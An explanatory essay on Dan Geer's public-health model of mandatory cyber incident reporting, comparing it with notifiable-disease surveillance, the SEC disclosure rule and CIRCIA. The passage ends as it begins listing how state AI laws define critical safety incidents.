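# Dan Geer's public-health model of cyber incident reporting and its use for AI

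## What Geer proposed in 2014 and why

Dan Geer, an American computer security specialist, proposed his public-health model of cyber incident reporting in August 2014, in a keynote speech at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He argued that the law should treat serious computer security failures much as it treats plague or anthrax, by requiring that each case be reported to an authority whether or not the victim agrees. For lesser failures, he proposed a voluntary scheme borrowed from aviation. Legislators and researchers have since enacted or proposed similar arrangements for AI failures, often without mentioning him.

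The model builds on the idea of a notifiable disease, one whose diagnosed cases doctors or laboratories must by law report to a health authority. More generally, mandatory reporting is a legal obligation, with penalties, to tell a designated body that a defined event has happened. The model also uses a severity threshold, which is the level of harm or danger above which the obligation applies. Its last basic concept is the near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who work on accident prevention for the US Department of Defense, explain that near misses are worth collecting because they may share precursors with accidents.

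Geer's doctorate was in biostatistics, which is unusual in his field. He received it from Harvard in 1988, and by 2014 he was chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit firm that invests in technology for the CIA and other US intelligence agencies (Black Hat, 2014). In his Black Hat speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) said more than once that he spoke only for himself. He made ten policy proposals, starting with mandatory reporting, but said that they were not ranked and that none was fully formed.

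### Why the CDC works

Geer began by asking what makes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) effective. He named three capabilities: mandatory reporting of communicable diseases, stored data and the analytic skill to distinguish a statistical anomaly from an outbreak, and "away teams" that can take charge when, for example, Ebola appears in Miami. He said that mandatory reporting is the most fundamental of the three and that everything beyond them is details.

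Geer gave no argument for that ranking, but one reason for it is that the analysts and the away teams both depend on reports. Analysts can't interpret twelve cases in a week unless they know how many a normal week brings, and a team can't travel to an outbreak that nobody has mentioned. This shows only that reports are necessary. They protect no one unless somebody reads them, and for serious cyber failures Geer's proposal covers little beyond the duty to report. He did not settle who should receive the reports (one of his questions to the audience allowed for either a branch of government or a private body) or say who would do the work of the away teams.

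Geer wanted mandatory reporting partly as a means of measurement. He had already argued for it in March 2014, in nearly the same words, in an essay that reached the nettime mailing list under the name dan (2014). There he wrote that decisions under uncertainty need statistics, particularly ratios, because ratios magnify trends and so show sooner whether a policy change is working. He then noted that statistics need data and moved directly to reportable diseases.

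### The argument from medical privacy

In the speech the case for compulsion arrives mostly as a string of questions to the audience. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A patient's medical privacy gives way when the disease endangers other people.
2. Cybersecurity failures also endanger other people.
3. The victims of such failures often do not know about them, or know and do not tell.
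4. Therefore the law should compel people to report such failures.

Geer made his point about privacy by comparing two kinds of hospital visit. On an ordinary visit, he said, a patient's data is shared strictly on a need-to-know basis. But a patient who checks in with bubonic plague, typhus or anthrax will have "zero privacy", because public health law in all fifty states makes those conditions reportable. "Zero privacy" overstates the precedent. The patient cannot keep the diagnosis from the health department, but the department does not usually publish the patient's name. The medical precedent supports confidential reporting to an authority, which is much less than public disclosure.

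Companies also keep quiet about cyber incidents for fear of liability, as Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) observed in *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Harvard paper on how to investigate such events. Patients aren't sued for catching a disease such as typhus. Knake and his colleagues concluded that an investigating board would first have difficulty finding out that an incident had happened at all. They noted that pilots have a powerful reason to comply with aviation's reporting rules because the authorities can revoke their certificates.

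In *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations*, an interview for the Internet Society (Clausing and Bhargava, 2016), Geer said that people who object on grounds of privacy may have "an argument of principle" but not "an argument of logic". His reply assumes that plague and computer break-ins are alike in the respects that matter. An objector who accepts the exception for plague can deny this without being inconsistent.

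In the interview, Geer illustrated how a cyber incident, like an infectious disease, can endanger others. Attackers had recently taken over large numbers of closed-circuit television cameras and used them to flood other people's systems with traffic, so the cameras' owners were unknowingly contributing to an attack. He added that failures nobody hears about are often "gateways or stair steps to other failures".

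But most intrusions do not visibly spread from one victim to the next. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that responds to break-ins. In cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, only 5% involved entry through another organisation's compromised accounts or systems. Some of those cases were serious. One suspected espionage group broke into an online software provider and from there into a US government body and a US legal organisation.

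The 5% also leaves out a less direct danger, in which victims have no contact with each other but run the same flawed program. Mandiant found that in August 2025 attackers had exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used package for running company operations. The extortion emails went out in September. A victim who noticed the attack and reported it in August could have warned the others. So I think the premise holds for some failures but not all, which is already a reason to have a threshold.

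To support his claim about victims who do not know or do not tell, Geer said that unrelated third parties discover 70-80% of data breaches. He took the figure from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* and said that the Index of Cyber Security confirmed it. The Index is less independent than it sounds, since Geer created it and it polls security practitioners. He pointed out that if the discoverers kept quiet, the victim might never know. In the 2016 interview he put the figure at 80% and said that it had not changed.

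The share of breaches that victims do not discover themselves is now lower, at least in Mandiant's cases, so 70-80% should not be quoted as a current figure. In 2025 victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time. An outside body such as a police force or a security company told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in 14%, usually in a ransom note. The share that victims did not find themselves was 67% in 2013 and 69% in 2014, close to what Geer reported at the time. It had fallen to 47% by 2016, when he said nothing had changed, and has since moved up and down, with 38% in 2017, 63% in 2022, 57% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Mandiant and Verizon count different populations of breaches, so the two series do not strictly contradict each other, and neither can include breaches that nobody discovered.

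Geer worried that whoever discovered an intrusion might stay silent, but extortionists want their victims to know. Mandiant found that the attackers themselves notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Excluding attacker notifications further reduces the share of cases that fit Geer's concern, to about a third. Those intrusions do tend to last longer, with a median of 25 days when an outside body warned the victim, compared with nine days when the victim found the intrusion.

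Victims can't report attacks they don't know about, so the natural remedy is to require whoever discovers an attack to report it. Geer considered this, asking whether a person who discovers a cyber attack has an ethical obligation to report it and whether the law should enforce that obligation. But his answer to the whole set of questions does not say who would have the duty to report.

Compulsory reporting is clearly useful, however, when victims know about an intrusion and say nothing. In the interview, Geer used the term "silent failure" for cases where a company finds an intruder, repairs the damage and tells no one. He said he sympathised, and compared it to driving off the end of a bridge without telling anybody. He considered it the kind of failure "we have more of than anything else".

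Geer cited precedents for mandatory reporting. Forty-six states already required companies to report breaches of personal data, and forty-eight penalised failure to report the sexual abuse of children. He also cited a federal statute that, in his summary, makes it a crime not to report a felony one knows about, but the statute applies only to people who also conceal the felony. These precedents show that the law can compel reports, but not that the reports would be worth their cost. According to a post on the security engineer Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, mandatory reports and investigations would yield better data and make firms bear some of the harm that their poor security does to others, but would be hard to implement and might cost more than they returned. The post describes a voluntary alternative modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, perhaps with incentives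 to take part.

### Two tiers

Geer proposed that the law require people to report cybersecurity failures above "some severity threshold that we have yet to negotiate". Reporting less severe failures would be voluntary.

Geer took the lower tier from *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014), which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published about two weeks before the speech. In the passage Geer read out, Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, proposes a consortium to collect data on cyber attacks against American companies, "using the model of voluntary reporting of near-miss incidents in aviation". The consortium would also help develop common terms and measures.

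Danzig reasons from aviation. Airlines must report accidents through the National Transportation Safety Board, but they need not report near misses, which are far more numerous and often just as informative. Attempts to require near-miss reports meet resistance because airlines fear for their reputations and legal position, and because near misses are more ambiguous than accidents. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), introduced in 2007, gets around this resistance. Airlines send it near-miss data, and it returns anonymised safety reports and comparisons to them and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

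The quotation ends there. Judging by the paragraph breaks in the published transcript, Geer himself then adds that 44 airlines now take part voluntarily and recommends combining the CDC's model with that of ASIAS.

The combination is therefore Geer's own, and it changes the purpose of the lower tier. Danzig wanted to pool information without much regulation. In slides of the same title for an August 2015 conference, Danzig (2015) still asked for an overview of attacks "without Too Much Government Control". Geer kept the voluntary scheme and added a compulsory one above it. Aviation has both tiers, with mandatory accident reports and voluntary near-miss reports, but Geer took the upper one from medicine, presumably because disease supports the argument about privacy and air accidents do not.

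ASIAS has a decent record of keeping its promises to those who report. Danzig credits the government contractor MITRE with establishing it, while ASIAS says the FAA and the aviation industry launched it jointly in October 2007. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, wrote in 2017 that almost 50 airlines were taking part. In ten years, no enforcement case had come from the programme's data, there had been no known security breach, and no airline had left over security or privacy. ASIAS aggregates its output so that nobody can trace a figure to a single operator.

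Voluntary reports are a poor way to measure how often incidents happen. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a *New York Times* investigation of the NASA database, a separate collection of confidential reports, in which near misses had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more. This is a real drawback for Geer's purpose, because he wanted ratios that reveal trends early.

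If a report above the threshold exposes a company to penalties and lawsuits, while a report below it is anonymous and optional, the company has a strong reason to judge its own incident minor. Severity can also change faster than anyone can classify it. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into a network and then pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant put the median time between entry and hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and at 22 seconds in 2025. An event that looked minor at first may therefore be serious by the time an employee reads the alert.

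Geer acknowledged that the comparison with disease was inexact. He noted that professionals treat diseases, while amateurs treat malware infections. Diseases spread within a jurisdiction before they become global, but malware is "global from the get-go". Diseases also behave predictably, while malware comes from "sentient opponents". He left these differences to be thought through later, and warned the audience that the proposal was neither easy nor free of side effects.

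### The forecast about public companies

By December 2016, when the Internet Society published its interview with him, Geer could point to wider recognition of the problem but to no new law, money or organisation. He was more confident about reporting, telling Clausing and Bhargava "It's going to happen", and he expected it to start with public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, had been extending its rules in that direction, and a cyber failure had clearly become "material", meaning important enough that shareholders should be told. Geer called reporting "a bad solution" but said "I don't have a better one".

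The forecast was broadly right. On 26 July 2023 the SEC voted 3-2 to require all companies registered with it to disclose material cyber incidents (HSF Kramer, *SEC finalizes new cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2023). Some regulated industries, such as banking, already had their own reporting duties. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) expected the first disclosures from about 18 December of that year. The regulations under CIRCIA, the 2022 act on critical infrastructure, were still to come at that time.

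The rule does not closely resemble disease reporting, however. A company has four business days to file, starting only when it decides that the incident is material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC finalizes cyber rules for public companies* explains that an incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important to an investment decision. Danger to others is not part of the test, so a small breach that gave attackers access to a hundred other firms could fall outside the rule if it did little harm to the company's own investors. The filing is also public, whereas a doctor's report is confidential.

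Opponents of the SEC's rule have jointly petitioned the agency to rescind the requirement to disclose incidents publicly. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported in June 2026 that banking groups wanted the rule gone but were asking Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information confidentially.

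## How disease reporting works and where the comparison with computers fails

Only state and local laws require doctors and laboratories to report diseases, and the states then voluntarily pass their cases on to the CDC, according to the CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*. Geer wanted cyber law to "mirror the CDC", but he spoke as if the CDC, as well as the states, mandated disease reports.

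### From the clinic to the CDC

In North Carolina in 2005, a doctor whose patient had salmonellosis, a bacterial food poisoning, might send a stool sample to a laboratory, which would grow *Salmonella* from it. State law required both the doctor and the person in charge of the laboratory to report the case to the health department (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011, *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*). Hospitals could report but did not have to. The deadline ranged from immediately to seven days, depending on the disease.

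A disease report typically goes to the county health department, then to the state, and finally to the CDC. The local department is often the one that can act on it. For instance, if a restaurant cook has hepatitis A, a department that learns of the case in time can offer the customers protective antibodies.

States differ in which diseases they make reportable, and some do not require reports of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection, and so send the CDC no cases of it. For diseases on the national list, the CDC asks states to telephone within 4 hours, telephone within 24 hours, or include the case in the next routine batch (*NNC Notification Requirements 2026*, 2026). The deadline can depend on how the patient fell ill. In *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, a CDC letter to state epidemiologists, McIntyre (2026) asks for notice of tularemia within 4 hours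 if nobody recognises the source or if it looks like bioterrorism or mass exposure, but only routine notice if the patient caught it naturally. A severity threshold for cyber incidents could likewise take account of how the attacker got in as well as the damage.

The 57 health departments that voluntarily report to the CDC (those of the states, New York City, Washington DC and five territories) share its aims. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that thousands of competing companies would volunteer reports. A federal duty to report cyber failures would go further than the CDC's voluntary arrangement, but no further than the duty each state already places on its doctors.

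### What counts as a case

Nobody can add up fifty states' figures unless the states count the same thing. A case definition, which sets fixed criteria for what counts as a case, is meant to ensure that they do. The CDC warns doctors not to use its definitions for diagnosis or treatment, because they are designed for counting. A doctor can properly treat someone for a disease even if the case never meets the definition.

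Each year the CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists review the national list and the definitions. For 2026 they added deaths of children from COVID-19 and disease caused by the Oropouche virus, removed "dengue-like illness", and revised the definitions of four other conditions. The CDC told users of its data that COVID-19 itself had left the list in 2025. Under the revised definition of campylobacteriosis, another food-borne infection, laboratory evidence alone can establish a case, and a patient who tests positive twice within 90 days, up from 30, counts once. The first change should raise the count and the second should lower it, even if the number of infections stays the same.

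Lyme disease shows how large such effects can be. From 2022, states with many cases could report them on laboratory evidence without investigating each patient's symptoms. In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, Kugeler, Earley and colleagues found that the 2022 count was 1.7 times the annual average for 2017–2019, and they attribute the increase to the new method rather than to greater risk. An analyst who did not know about the change would have mistaken the increase for an epidemic. Even the 2022 count of 62,551 cases was far below the roughly 500,000 diagnoses a year estimated from insurance records, according to Scientific American's *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance*.

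### Six reports for a hundred infections

Reporting completeness is the share of cases that reach the health authority, measured against either all cases that occurred or only those that doctors diagnosed. The two measures can differ widely. The CDC's *Limitations of Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Recommendations for Improvement* illustrates this with shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, using figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 1977. The right-hand column below adds a rough cyber counterpart for each stage.

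| Stage | People left, of 100 infected | Cyber counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | An intruder gets in |
| Has symptoms | 76 | Something visibly goes wrong |
| Sees a doctor | 28 | The victim calls a specialist |
| Doctor takes a culture | 9 | The specialist collects evidence |
| Culture is positive | 7 | The evidence confirms a break-in |
| Health department receives a report | 6 | Somebody tells the authority |

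A legal duty to report operates almost entirely on the last step, where it works well: six of the seven confirmed cases are reported. But 93 of the 100 infections are lost before that step, mostly because the patient felt fine, stayed at home or never had a test. Geer's "silent failures" also occur at the last step, so a reporting law could get them reported, but not intrusions that the company never noticed.

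Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that national counts of shigellosis should be multiplied by 20 to estimate the true number of infections. This is close to the figure from the table, which is 100 divided by 6, or about 17. Other researchers have proposed multiplying by 38 for infections that cause milder, non-bloody diarrhoea and by 2 for those that typically cause severe illness. Correcting a count this way therefore requires a separate study of each kind of event, and cybersecurity has few such studies.

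Disease reports can show trends even when most infections go unreported. Suppose that 6% of infections reach the health department every year. If infections rise by 20%, from 10,000 to 12,000, reports also rise by 20%, from 600 to 720. The CDC's guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems accept such data on condition that completeness, the share of infections reported, stays "reasonably constant". If completeness climbs from 6% to 9% while infections remain at 10,000, reports still rise by half. New tests, greater awareness and changes in method can all cause such a rise, so epidemiologists investigating an apparent outbreak often begin by checking for them.

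A new reporting law complicates Geer's plan to judge policies by ratios because it changes how incidents are counted. Reported incidents would rise steeply in the law's first years as companies learned about the duty to report, and analysts could infer almost nothing about security from that rise.

### Which cases go missing

The North Carolina study measured completeness, the share of diagnosed cases that were reported to the state. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues identified patients at eight large health systems whose records had a diagnostic code for any of 53 reportable diseases, then looked for each patient in the state's files. From 2000 to 2006, completeness was below 50% for 49 of the diseases.

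The other four diseases were human rabies, staphylococcal food poisoning and two kinds of *Vibrio* infection. They had 29 coded patients between them, and the state had received no reports of these patients. The four diseases' high percentages come from a statistical adjustment that pulls estimates based on very few patients towards the figures for similar diseases. In the raw data, completeness was below 50% for all 53 diseases.

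Reporting was 44.8% complete for salmonellosis but 3.2% complete for toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous reaction to bacterial toxins. A positive culture and a compatible illness are enough to establish salmonellosis. Toxic shock has no specific test, so somebody must go through the patient's notes and find at least four symptoms. When a definition is based on a laboratory test, the laboratory must also report the case, even if the doctor forgets. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues conclude that definitions should be simple. In March 2026, Colorado went further and made 18 pathogens reportable by laboratories alone, according to the Colorado Medical Society's *Revised disease reporting regulations, webpage, and posters*. A cyber definition such as "ransomware encrypted files on a server" resembles the definition of salmonellosis, while "a serious compromise of security" is closer to that of toxic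 shock.

These percentages are probably too low, because hospitals sometimes enter the wrong code and each miscoded patient counts as an unreported case. The study's records included nine patients coded as having smallpox, which no longer exists in the United States. In a separate check, only 29% of patients coded for tuberculosis had it. The state had reports for 100 of the 1,439 patients coded for tuberculosis, or 7%. If only 29% of those patients had the disease, there were about 417 cases, and the state had reports for 24% of them. Codes for common, easily diagnosed diseases were right more than 80% of the time. Part of the gap between salmonellosis and toxic shock may therefore reflect worse coding of the harder diagnosis, though coding is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference.

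Severe diseases were not always reported either. The CDC considers meningococcal disease, which can kill quickly, likely to be reported accurately once a clinician diagnoses it, yet the North Carolina figure was 21%. Some doctors say they do not report because they do not know the rules or assume that the laboratory will do it. Others say they find the form tedious or believe that the health department does nothing with it. The CDC thinks that agencies can fix most of these problems, and one method is to telephone doctors instead of waiting for their reports. When Kentucky tried that for hepatitis A in 1983, it spent about $4,300, found nine extra cases and prevented an estimated seven more. The number of legally reportable cases that get reported depends on such practical matters, though Geer called everything beyond his three capabilities "details".

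Underreporting is more misleading because the unreported cases are not a random sample. The CDC names two biases. Doctors report severe cases more readily than mild ones, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is, and they are more likely to report a disease when it is in the news. Both biases affected reporting of the 1981 outbreak of toxic shock syndrome associated with tampons. Early reports gave a much higher ratio of deaths to cases than later studies found, and once the publicity faded, reported cases fell faster than actual ones.

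Geer's two tiers would build the first bias into the law, since companies would have to report severe failures but could keep quiet about the rest. That is defensible if the aim is to respond to dangerous incidents, but nobody could add the tiers together to learn what share of intrusions become serious.

### The denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether security was improving. In "The Denominator" (2015), a column for the computing association USENIX, Geer discussed a paper by the political scientist Eric Jardine. Jardine argued that cyberspace was safer than people thought because security companies published numbers of attacks without adjusting for the growth of the internet. Geer agreed that it makes no sense to report the amount of mayhem without the amount of opportunity for it. That opportunity is the exposure denominator, the amount of activity in which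 an event could have happened.

In an invented example, 100,000 companies are online one year and intruders break into 1,000 of them, a rate of 10 per thousand. The next year 150,000 companies are online and intruders break into 1,200, a rate of 8 per thousand. The number of break-ins has risen by 20%, but the rate has fallen by 20%. Geer estimated that the network was growing by 35% a year. At that pace, incidents would also have to grow by 35% a year to keep the rate level.

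Epidemiologists generally get the population counts they need to calculate disease rates from someone else, often the Census Bureau, but computer security has no census. In *Cybersecurity Public Health*, Shostack illustrates the problem with a security vendor's report in which manufacturers made up 16% of the customers who asked for help with an incident in 2024. If manufacturers are 32% of the vendor's customers, they ask for help half as often as the average customer, but if they are 8%, they ask twice as often. The vendor did not publish manufacturers' share of its customers, so a reader cannot tell whether manufacturing is unusually safe or dangerous.

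Geer had doubts about Jardine's remedy. The proper denominator is everything that could have gone wrong, which he thought was impossible to count because connected systems are so complex. He also worried about fat tails, where rare events are so large that they dominate the total. In a power law, where the probability of an event falls as a fixed power of its size, the variance is finite only if the exponent exceeds 3. Geer asserted that the exponent for cyberspace is too low to meet this condition, although he offered no estimate of it. If he is right, most years could seem better than the one before, until one is worse than any so far.

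Geer's example is from September 2001, when a worm called Nimda was rapidly installing back doors on computers. An older virus, E911, made modems repeatedly dial the American emergency number. Nobody thought to send E911 through Nimda's back doors. If anyone had, Geer believed, the country would have had no emergency telephone service by morning. A tally of that week's incidents would include every Nimda infection but omit this near miss.

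Even if damage has a fat-tailed distribution, an authority with a sound denominator can estimate how often intruders succeed. But it cannot expect next year's average damage per incident to be similar to the past average.

### Geer's three differences

Of the three differences Geer conceded between disease and malware, some make a reporting scheme's counts unreliable, while others mainly make the counts harder to act on.

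The main problem with amateurs treating malware is that infections become hard to measure. In the shigellosis table, every stage after the visit to the doctor depends on a trained person who recognises a case and records it. States also know who their doctors are, and some send them the reporting rules with a new licence. A household or small firm that wipes an infected laptop leaves no record. Disease reporting suggests a partial solution, which is to rely on laboratories. The equivalent for computers is security companies and software makers, which detect infections automatically and could report them in bulk. Microsoft, for example, delivers a malware removal tool every month through Windows Update. But this approach may miss the computers one would most like to know about. The CyberGreen Institute's *Inaugural Workshop on Cyber Public Health* (2024) points out that computers with updates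 switched off may be infected without anyone detecting it.

The global spread of malware hinders the response to incidents more than it hinders counting them. A county can trace the customers of one restaurant, but it can't contain an attack that arrives in forty countries on the same morning. Speed makes containment even harder, because reports can arrive too late to help. In the shigellosis study, a case took 11 days from first symptoms to reach the local health department, long enough for the patient to infect others who then infected more people, and 29 days to reach the CDC. Such delays are tolerable for annual statistics. Counting can also work across borders, as it does across the American states, if the authorities share a definition and don't each count the same multinational company.

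"Sentient opponents" weaken the comparison most because they can change both their methods and the share of incidents that gets reported. Attackers adapt when defences improve, much as bacteria can evolve resistance to drugs, but unlike bacteria they can also study the reporting rules. A trend in reports is readable only while the share of incidents reported holds steady. If attackers become stealthier, victims find fewer intrusions and the count falls while the danger grows. If they switch from spying to extortion, they announce themselves in ransom notes, and the count rises even though break-ins have not.

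Participants in the CyberGreen Institute's workshop disputed the contrast between mindless diseases and intelligent attackers. They noted that public health also deals with harm that people cause, such as tobacco companies promoting smoking for profit. Their point is fair when applied to response, since health officials have long experience of opponents who lobby and advertise, but it is weaker when applied to measurement, since a cigarette maker cannot hide a tumour from a doctor who is looking for it. The institute also acknowledges in its report that human adversaries design malware to adapt fast, while biological pathogens evolve slowly.

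### A national system without agreed units

Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) make the fullest recent case for copying public health in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*. They find that cybersecurity lacks three things that epidemiologists take for granted: an agreed population (which might consist of users, devices, accounts, networks or organisations), an agreed outcome to measure, and a good account of how threats spread. Geer's model needs an agreed population as its denominator and an agreed outcome to write a case definition. Understanding how threats spread matters more to those who must contain an attack.

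Dykstra and Yurcik nevertheless want a federal Cyber Public Health System that would set definitions, collect data, test defences and coordinate responses. They argue that when a company improves its security, it also protects others but cannot charge them for the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for everyone. Companies underinvest in data and common standards for the same reason. On this argument, the missing definitions are a reason to create the system, because the market will not supply them.

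I find that persuasive for standards and statistics, but less so for the results they hope for. They point out that American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900 and credit public health with 25 of them. Vaccines and sanitation account for much of that gain, and the figure does not isolate what reporting contributed. They also call cyber incident reporting voluntary, which overlooks the SEC's rule for public companies. They argue that computers suit experiments better than patients do, because an owner can wipe a compromised machine and start again. This "reversibility" does not extend to stolen data, or to patients in a hospital that ransomware has shut down. Shostack cites research by McGlave and colleagues that found higher mortality among hospital patients during such attacks.

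A federal system would also depend on the government's willingness to publish. In September 2025 the US health department indefinitely paused a CDC project to provide real-time information on 127 notifiable diseases, according to the Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). Shostack's proposed Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics would have the same weakness unless the law protected its independence.

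Dykstra and Yurcik do not cite Geer, and the resemblance alone does not show that their plan derives from his. Geer is linked to the wider movement through "CyberGreen Metrics", a paper he wrote in 2016. He cited it in a 2020 USENIX column that called for a measure of how far one person's computing endangers others. He compared this to wearing a face mask, which protects other people more than the wearer. He also asked what cybersecurity's equivalent might be of the quality-adjusted life year, a unit health economists use to combine the length and quality of life.

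Public-health methods have already worked on a smaller scale. In 2011 Shostack used data on the incidence of malware and how it spread to persuade Microsoft to send out a fix for Autorun, a Windows feature that malware exploited. According to the CyberGreen Institute, infections dropped sharply and stayed down for more than a year. Incidence is the share of a population that acquires a condition in a given time, so calculating it requires a denominator. A company that services its own customers' computers can find one more easily than a national authority that has yet to decide whether to count computers, accounts or companies.

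## Which incidents must be reported under cyber and AI law

Geer left the severity threshold for reporting to be negotiated later. A threshold can depend on the kind of event or on how much harm it did. Disease-reporting laws mostly go by the kind of event, so a doctor must report a case of plague even if the patient recovers and infects nobody. The main American cyber and AI laws mostly go by harm, and many of the arguments about them are ultimately about that choice.

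### CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It is closer to Geer's model than the SEC's rule is, because organisations will report confidentially to a government agency and not publicly to investors. They will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the duty covers, and the duty does not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect.

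CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. According to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), it would apply to every organisation too large to count as a small business in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and communications. Smaller organisations would also have to report if they met criteria specific to their sector. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

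Under the proposal, an incident counts if it meets any of four tests: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, somebody stole data, altered it or made it unreachable), a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise involving a third party. The affected system does not itself have to be critical infrastructure.

Words like "substantial" and "serious" leave much to judgement. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, several participants warned that the standard would overwhelm the agency with reports of little value. CISA officials repeatedly asked speakers to suggest objective criteria, but did not promise to narrow the standard.

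A reporting threshold can also be too high to produce much information. American electricity companies already report incidents under an industry standard called CIP-008-6. They filed sixteen reports in the standard's first four years, none of which met its definition of a reportable incident, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026).

CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for its final rule, and then a target of May 2026. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 for a review that can take up to 90 days. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found the rule still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Reporting was still voluntary for the companies the Act was meant to cover, more than four years after Congress passed it.

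*Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) proposes a broader requirement than even the finished rule would impose, with all public and private organisations reporting to both CISA and the FBI. Like Geer, P'ng argues explicitly from public health, and adds that voluntary reports are too patchy for the authorities to rely on. P'ng cites a 2015 article by Elaine Sedenberg and Deirdre Mulligan for this argument, so its resemblance to Geer's speech is not evidence that it came from there.

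P'ng's best evidence concerns Hive, a ransomware group that attacked more than 1,500 organisations. The FBI gained access to the group's list of victims and found that only about 20% had reported to law enforcement. Investigators seldom have such a list to check reports against, so this is an unusually direct measure of how many victims report. A legal requirement to report would probably raise the figure but, judging by North Carolina's disease reports, might not bring it near 100%.

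### Objections to compulsory reports

The law firm Wiley, which advises companies during cyber incidents, objected to compulsory reporting before CIRCIA passed. Its article *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming* responded to proposals that followed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Several of its complaints came up again at the 2026 town halls.

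One complaint is that reporting requirements duplicate each other. In September 2023 there were already 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. At a Government Accountability Office panel in July 2026, financial-sector participants said one incident could require a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, another to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and a third to the SEC within four business days. Each agency had its own definition of a reportable incident.

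The usual reply is that agencies should share forms and definitions. In one small example, electricity companies can file their CIP-008-6 reports on a form that the Department of Energy already uses. CIRCIA also excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has sent another agency a substantially similar report on a similar timetable and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones. How well it fits will depend on whether CISA names requirements that qualify.

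Companies also object to doing paperwork in the first hours of an attack, when the same people are trying to contain it. Wiley argued that 24 hours is often too short to establish reliable facts, and complained of a questionnaire for energy companies that ran to more than 40 pages. CISA answers that an organisation can send what it knows within 72 hours and supplement it later, though Wiley had warned that frequent updates could also become a burden. CISA's approach helps only if the first notice is short, and so far the agency has only invited suggestions for trimming the contents.

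CIRCIA protects a company's incident report, but not the conduct that led to the incident. Regulators cannot base enforcement on what a company reports, the public cannot obtain the report under freedom-of-information law, and filing it does not waive legal privilege. Customers can still sue over the break-in if careless security let the attackers in. P'ng acknowledges that wider immunity might have attracted more voluntary reports, but would have reduced accountability for negligence. The protection also does not cover answers that CISA obtains by subpoena, as Balonis pointed out, so a company has a reason to report before CISA issues one.

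The incentive not to look is harder to deal with. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a developer must report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the developer benefits from doing them badly or not at all. They propose setting minimum requirements. CIRCIA has a similar weakness, because the 72 hours start only when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened. A company with no monitoring may never reach that point, like the shigellosis patients who never saw a doctor.

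Wiley also doubted that the government would make much use of the reports. It said policymakers had apparently not checked whether existing mandatory schemes had produced useful intelligence. P’ng describes a case in which a report led the FBI to the attackers' infrastructure, where investigators identified the next intended targets, whom they then warned. The case shows that reports can protect others, which was Geer's justification for requiring them, but one case can't show that they usually do.

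### Critical safety incidents

Three American states have passed laws that require reports of AI incidents: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). They apply to developers of "frontier models", which means models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. All three define a critical safety incident identically. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, the term covers four kinds of event:

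1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
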